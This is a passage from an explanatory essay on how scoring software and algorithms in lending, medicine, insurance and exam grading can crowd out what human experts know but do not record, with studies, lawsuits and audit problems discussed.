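Deliberate gaming might do less harm here than elsewhere. A nurse who charts more often because she wants a doctor to come is still expressing concern, and the score still reflects it. Harm is more likely if managers also use charting records to judge nurses' work, since nurses would then chart to look diligent. A hospital could test for such changes in charting by hiding the score on randomly chosen units for a few months. If nurses' checks predicted patients' decline better on those units than on the others, seeing the score would have made the checks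 a weaker sign of concern.

In *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, Yuan (2026) proposes extending the idea to expert work in general. Software would collect traces of what experts sense over months or years, look for patterns, and ask the experts whether the patterns mean anything. One of Yuan's signals is "coherence degradation", as when a design director feels that a project is falling apart before any deadline slips. A new kind of employee, the "cognitive operations manager", would look after the system.

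This is a proposal without a working system or data. Yuan acknowledges risks including rigid categories that distort what experts know, patterns that are only noise, and employers who use the traces to monitor their staff's moods. The system would present each signal as a hypothesis for experts to accept or reject, to guard against false ones. But experts can be wrong about their own intuitions. CONCERN's developers could check its signal against deaths and transfers, but there is no agreed measure of whether a project has lost its coherence. Without such a measure, the software could learn which hunches experts want confirmed.

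### Limiting what one model can do

The methods so far are meant to bring human knowledge into the calculation. Another approach keeps that knowledge separate and limits how much the calculation can change the decision. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the reasoning in a 2014 essay that contrasts "sequence thinking" with "cluster thinking". A sequence thinker builds one model of the decision, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several angles, draws a conclusion from each, and gives each conclusion a limited weight based on how much it deserves trust.

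Suppose a foundation is choosing between two programs. A spreadsheet multiplies the number of people reached by the chance of success and the benefit to each, and program A scores 50 times as high as program B. But staff who visited A distrust its managers, and earlier programs like it have mostly failed. A sequence thinker puts these doubts into the spreadsheet. Even if the doubts cut A's chance of success to a tenth of the original estimate, A still scores five times as high as B.

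A cluster thinker might give the spreadsheet a weight of 2, and the visit and the track record 1.5 each:

total = 2 × s₁ + 1.5 × s₂ + 1.5 × s₃

Each s runs from 1 (strongly for A) to −1 (strongly for B). The spreadsheet can add at most 2 and the other two subtract 3, so the foundation chooses B. If a typing error then makes A look 5,000 times as good as B, the sequence thinker becomes even more certain, while the cluster thinker's total doesn't change.

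This approach directly addresses Tribe's worry about the dwarfing of soft variables, because no number can grow large enough to dwarf them. The drawback is that it would undervalue A if A really were 5,000 times as good, which it might be. The argument for accepting that risk is that an extreme result from a long chain of guesses is more often a sign of a mistake than of a rare opportunity. That seems right for charity spreadsheets full of guesses, but much less so for a score that a county has checked against thousands of outcomes.

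Karnofsky argued from experience and reasoning, not from an experiment. Dawes found that formulas giving every fact equal weight predicted well, which offers some indirect support because equal weights also stop any one fact from dominating. But Dawes fixed the weights in advance. Someone who sets new weights for each decision can choose ones that produce the answer they already wanted.

The limit can also protect prejudice. Suppose a lender's model, which has a good record, estimates an applicant's chance of default at 2%. The loan officer feels that the applicant "isn't our kind of customer" and counts this as a separate angle with its own weight. By design, the limit stops the evidence of creditworthiness from outweighing that feeling, however strong the evidence becomes. Karnofsky accepted that sequence thinking makes a person's reasoning easier for others to inspect. A lender could require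 a justification for each angle, for instance that it meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition, and could compare decisions across groups of applicants. To find out which hunches deserved any weight, it would have to record them, at least roughly.

### Laws that reserve room for the individual case

Some laws require decision-makers to consider a person's own circumstances whatever the software recommends. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software must use the patient's medical history and individual clinical circumstances, and may not base its determination solely on group data. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider what the patient's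 own doctor recommends.

Under the last requirement, the reviewer has to consider what the treating doctor puts in the request, even if the insurer's software has no field for it. For example, the doctor may know that a patient lives alone and can't manage the cheaper treatment at home. But the requirement protects only what the doctor thinks to write down. The law also covers clinical circumstances, so an insurer might argue that some facts about a patient's home life don't count.

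Courts have also limited how much a decision can rest on a score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a risk score when sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence, and that they must explain what else supports the sentence. The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

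These rules specify who decides and what they must look at, but they can't easily control how much weight each factor gets. A reviewer can read a doctor's letter and still give it none, and a judge can list reasons for a sentence that the score had already suggested. The written reasons will look the same either way. A regulator could learn more by having an insurer's reviewers judge pairs of realistic test files that are identical except that one includes a decisive fact in the doctor's letter. If the reviewers denied both versions equally often, the letters would not be affecting their decisions.

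## Losses found in lending, medicine and public services

To show that crowding out caused a loss, a study has to establish that an unrecorded factor was informative, that the system reduced its use, and that outcomes got worse as a result. Few studies establish all three. Falling house prices can increase a lender's losses after it adopts a score, and a doctor can overlook a patient's money troubles without using any software.

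### Mortgages sold to investors

In the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders sold more and more of their mortgages to investors. For subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with poor credit histories, the share rose from about 30% of new loans in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied how this affected the information lenders used. (The figures here come from that draft. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the final version in 2015.)

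Investors who bought mortgages could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A loan officer could find out more, for example that the borrower might soon lose his job or that an appraiser had inflated the home's value. But investors couldn't verify such things, so they wouldn't pay more for a loan that an officer had checked carefully. A lender that expected to sell the loan therefore had little reason to spend an officer's time checking it.

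Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and down payment. Ninety have a 5% chance of defaulting and ten have a 60% chance, and a lender can tell them apart only by interviewing them.

| | Officer interviews applicants | Officer uses only the records |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 90 | 100 |
| Default rate predicted from past loans, made after interviews | 5% | 5% |
| Actual default rate | 5% | 10.5% |

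Every borrower's record is the same in both columns, so the model has no way to register that the interviews have stopped.

Rajan and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on most of the subprime loans that lenders had sold. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Interest rates for borrowers with the same credit score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where a loan officer's extra knowledge should matter most.

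The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, but the model had predicted only about 6%. Its errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. From 2003 onward, they were also larger for borrowers who hadn't fully documented their income and assets. In a similar test on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

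Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation. To allow for them, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year and then gave it the actual change in each state's house prices over the next two years, which no lender could have known. The table shows how far the model still underpredicted the default rate, in percentage points:

| Loans issued in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted each year | Refitted and given future house prices |
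|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices explain many of the errors but not all of them, and they can't easily explain the errors for loans from 2004 and earlier, because national prices had not yet fallen in those loans' first two years. Interest rates at each score converged, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that selling loans gave lenders cheaper money and let them accept riskier borrowers. Lenders would have charged those borrowers more, so rates at each score would have spread out.

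Kiefer and Mayock (2020) complicate this account in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a study of millions of mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016. They found that default models could also be very inaccurate after 2008, when private investors had almost stopped buying newly packaged mortgages. They attribute the errors to changes in the economy that alter what a given credit score or down payment implies about default, a problem that machine learning didn't solve.

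Comparisons of sold and unsold loans also conflict. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found that loans sold to private investors did worse than similar unsold ones, most clearly among prime mortgages, which go to borrowers with good credit. For subprime mortgages, the kind Rajan and colleagues studied, his baseline estimates showed sold loans doing better. *Securitization and Loan Performance* (2014) reports that one large bank screened applicants less carefully when it was likely to sell the loan, yet the loans it kept did worse than those it sold, possibly because buyers could turn down loans that already looked bad.

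Lenders almost certainly came to rely more on the recorded factors, and this probably made some loans worse, but nobody can say how many. The shift happened because loan officers had less reason to find out anything that wouldn't be recorded, not because a score persuaded them to doubt what they knew. The people who would bear the losses could see only the record. This is close to Nguyen's point that data are portable because they leave out what strangers can't use.

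### Giving lenders a slider

A field experiment on business credit has a much better design. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with Credit2B, a company whose software scores business customers and recommends how much credit to give them. Its clients are suppliers that lend by letting customers pay later. At many of these firms, staff needed the software's credit report to get a loan approved. Some had to follow its recommendation, while others could depart from it, sometimes only with a senior manager's approval.

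In December 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit line, and told them to use it if they had their own information about a customer. Moving the slider changed the credit report, so a lender could act on private information and still have a report on file that supported the decision. None of the lenders knew about the experiment.

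Lenders with the slider began to depart more from the recommendations, and over the next two months late payments fell 13% more for them than for the others. The gain came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media. The software may have learned enough about those customers by itself.

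Lenders with the slider did worse with customers that several suppliers were competing for. They may have accepted the extra risk to win business, since their total orders grew much more than other lenders' did. Their decisions look bad if judged only by late payments, but a sales director might think the extra orders were worth the risk.

The lenders' notes give some idea of what they knew. Lenders who departed furthest from the software's recommendation for a customer were more likely to have written a comment about that customer in the previous year. One lender noted that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start.

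This experiment comes closest to meeting the full standard. Lenders received the slider at random, so it probably caused the difference in payments, and the improvement suggests that they had useful information that their usual procedure had kept out of some decisions. But every lender still had the software, so the experiment can't show that any of them would have done better without it. Two months is also a short time to judge a loan, and Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

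### Loan officers with the final say

Newer studies suggest that useful private information often comes with other influences that cancel its benefit. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model made all its lending decisions. The company then brought back loan officers, partly because the model was rejecting too many applicants. An officer now reads the model's recommendation, interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, and decides.

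For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the company's profit with what it would have earned on the model's terms. On average, the officers' decisions reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they improved it in 52% of cases. Officers did better when they had noted information outside the usual data, such as whether an applicant's family would help with repayments or why someone was suing the business. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, late on Fridays, when they might be trying to meet a weekly target, and in the half hour before dinner.

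Fatigue and complicated applications explained more than three times as much of the variation in officers' results as outside information did. In July 2024 the company began to weigh defaults explicitly when it evaluated officers. After that, outside information added more to profit, but fatigue and complexity did more damage.

The average may undervalue the officers because it covers only loans they approved. If an officer learned in an interview that a business was about to close and turned it down, the average wouldn't include the money saved. The comparison also depends on guessing how each loan would have turned out on different terms. For 61% of the approved loans, the model had recommended lending nothing.

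A randomized experiment in car lending suggests that a lender can gain from using an algorithm even if it loses its staff's private information about borrowers. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that loans approved and priced by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those handled by people, and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones, where their mistakes outweighed the benefit of anything extra they knew about the borrowers.

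How an organization presents the advice may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. The officers did better with the same advice, but they might have improved by rereading the recorded factors more carefully rather than by using information the AI lacked.

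### The patient's circumstances

In medicine, the best evidence on neglected circumstances comes from studies that did not involve AI. A *contextual error* is a treatment plan that fails because it ignores the patient's circumstances. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* gives the example of a diabetic patient whose blood sugar is rising because their caregiver has fallen ill. A doctor who sees only the blood test may prescribe more insulin, when the patient needs someone to help with meals and medicine.

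*Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010) describes a study in which actors posing as patients made nearly 400 visits to more than 100 doctors, who didn't know which patients were actors. The actors followed scripts, some of which included a clue that something in the patient's life mattered. According to Weiner (2013), doctors gave appropriate care in 73% of visits when following the medical evidence was enough, but in only 22% when the patient's circumstances called for a different plan.

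Part of that drop probably occurred because the cases were harder. When the scripts instead contained a medical complication, doctors gave appropriate care in 38% of visits. According to *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, doctors who overlooked clues to patients' circumstances were also more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit.

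*Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* reports similar results for real patients, who recorded 4,496 visits at clinics for US military veterans. The recordings contained 6,860 clues to possibly relevant circumstances, such as a patient mentioning missed appointments. Clinicians followed up 3,768 of the clues and found a relevant circumstance in 57% of those cases. Patients volunteered another 821 circumstances.

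If the clues that clinicians ignored were as likely to reveal a circumstance as the ones they followed up, they pointed to nearly 1,800 more circumstances. Even after subtracting the 821 that patients volunteered, about 950 remain that nobody mentioned. The true number could be lower, since clinicians may have followed up the most promising clues. Before receiving any feedback, clinicians took into account only 67% of the circumstances that were revealed.

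The unrecorded factor certainly mattered in these studies, because the researchers wrote the scripts to make it decisive. But the doctors neglected it even with no score to distract them, so the studies don't test whether AI makes the problem worse. They do show that unaided doctors are a low standard to compare AI with.

Software can also be designed to draw attention to a patient's life. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of prompts that told doctors about patients' circumstances. Doctors with the prompts took those circumstances into account more often, but their patients' health did not measurably improve. The software drew on the patient's record and a pre-visit questionnaire, so it could prompt doctors only about things that somebody had thought to ask.

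In the mammography experiments, software led readers to miss cancers, but those cancers were in the images the software had analyzed. Sending the actors to doctors with and without an AI's recommendation would be a direct test, but no experiment has done this yet.

### Nursing care cut to a prediction

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, alleges a nearly complete case of crowding out. It concerns nH Predict, a program from the company's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care they will need after leaving the hospital.

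Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. They say the algorithm, nH Predict, cut off his coverage. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is only a guide to what care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

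The 90% figure in the complaint is the share of denials that were reversed after patients appealed, though people often quote it as the program's error rate. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, two patients would appeal and one or two would win. We can infer almost nothing from those two cases about the other 998. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but very sick people may be least able to.

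Reversals are also common without nH Predict. Private Medicare plans as a whole denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those appealed. So a 90% reversal rate suggests a problem with how insurers deny care in general, but it is weak evidence that nH Predict is worse than other insurers' methods.

The strongest evidence that the program crowded out other information is a target set for staff. According to Potter, a longtime critic of the insurance industry, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. Even if staff could average over all their patients, they would have to offset an extra week for a widow who couldn't yet climb her stairs by shortening someone else's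 stay. A case manager might therefore know why she needed the week and still be unable to give it to her.

As of late September 2026, the case was unresolved and no court had decided whether any of this happened as the plaintiffs say. They filed the suit in November 2023, and Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that it could involve thousands of people in 21 states. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs pursue UnitedHealth for breach of contract and of its duty of good faith. UnitedHealth has since had to hand over internal information. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

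### Exam grades without exams

In 2020, an algorithm openly overrode teachers' judgment across England. The government had canceled school exams because of the pandemic and asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have received and to rank the students in each subject. Teachers tend to estimate generously, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to keep grades in line with earlier years.

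For larger classes, the model used the teachers' rankings but not their grades. It calculated a spread of grades for each school, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for the current students' earlier exam results. It then assigned those grades in order of rank. If the model allowed a class of 30 three A grades but the teacher thought six students deserved one, the fourth-ranked student would get a B however good she was. The teacher might know that this was an unusually strong year, but the calculation reflected that only as far as it showed up in the students' earlier exams.

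For very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' grades because it had too little data to use its model. Private schools have more small classes, so their students benefited more from teachers' generous grading. When the results came out in August, about 39% of A-level grades, which decide university places, were lower than the teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government let students have the teacher's grade unless the model's was higher.

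The teachers' grades also had serious faults. The share of A-levels graded A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Earlier research had also found bias in the grades that teachers predict for university applications. In 2016, Gill Wyness reported that only 16% of applicants had achieved the results their teachers predicted and that 75% had done worse. But able students from poor families were more likely than those from rich families to do better than predicted.

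The system reduced the influence of what teachers knew, as Ofqual designed it to. Nobody sat the exams that would have shown whether the model or the teachers were right, so there is no direct way to establish whether students lost by it overall. The model and the teachers probably made different mistakes. The model's were worst for a brilliant student at a school with poor past results, which is the closest an exam system comes to a broken-leg case. The model replaced the teacher's decision instead of advising on it, so the episode is also weak evidence about decision support.

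### Why audits miss these losses

An auditor checking whether a decision neglected something usually starts with the file, but the neglected factor isn't recorded there. When a doctor prescribes more insulin for a patient whose carer is ill, the chart shows high blood sugar followed by the standard treatment, which is good care by most measures of quality. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* describes such lapses as "not discoverable without direct observation", and cites research with actors posing as patients in which nearly a third of the physical examination steps that doctors recorded had never taken place.

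More files of the same kind don't help an auditor assess a factor that all of them omit, just as data from more calls wouldn't help a model account for tone of voice if nobody recorded it.

Checking the model's predictions against outcomes can even hide the loss. In the mortgage example, the default rate doubled when officers stopped interviewing applicants. The old model predicted 5%, so an auditor would notice the change at first. But once the lender refits the model to its recent loans, the prediction rises to 10.5%, which matches the actual rate, and the model passes the audit. An interview would still prevent more than half of the defaults. Something like this may have begun to happen with real mortgages, since refitting the model each year removed over 40% of its error for loans issued in 2005 without making any of those loans safer.

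Records of overrides should be more useful, because they show where someone disagreed with the system. But Credit2B's software didn't save lenders' slider adjustments, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from how much credit each customer received. Even a complete log would omit cases where a screener noticed something but decided it wasn't worth arguing about. Appeals are also incomplete, because they come only from people who know that something went wrong and are well enough to complain. In bail and child welfare, the decision also prevents anyone from observing what would have happened otherwise.

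Auditors also lose their comparison group once everyone uses the system. Costello and colleagues could measure the slider's effect because half of the lenders didn't have it. A hospital that gives every doctor the same AI on the same day can only compare results from before and after, and its patients, staff and treatments may also have changed between the two periods.

Using actors as patients avoids much of this problem, because the researchers write the missing fact into the script and know what the doctor should have found. A county could test its child welfare hotline the same way, using trained callers who mention a visiting relative only if the screener asks who else sees the child. If the county randomly assigned low scores to some of these calls, it could find out whether screeners ask less often when they see a low score. The callers would have to reveal themselves before anyone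 sent an investigator, so the test would measure what screeners overlook but not how that affects children.
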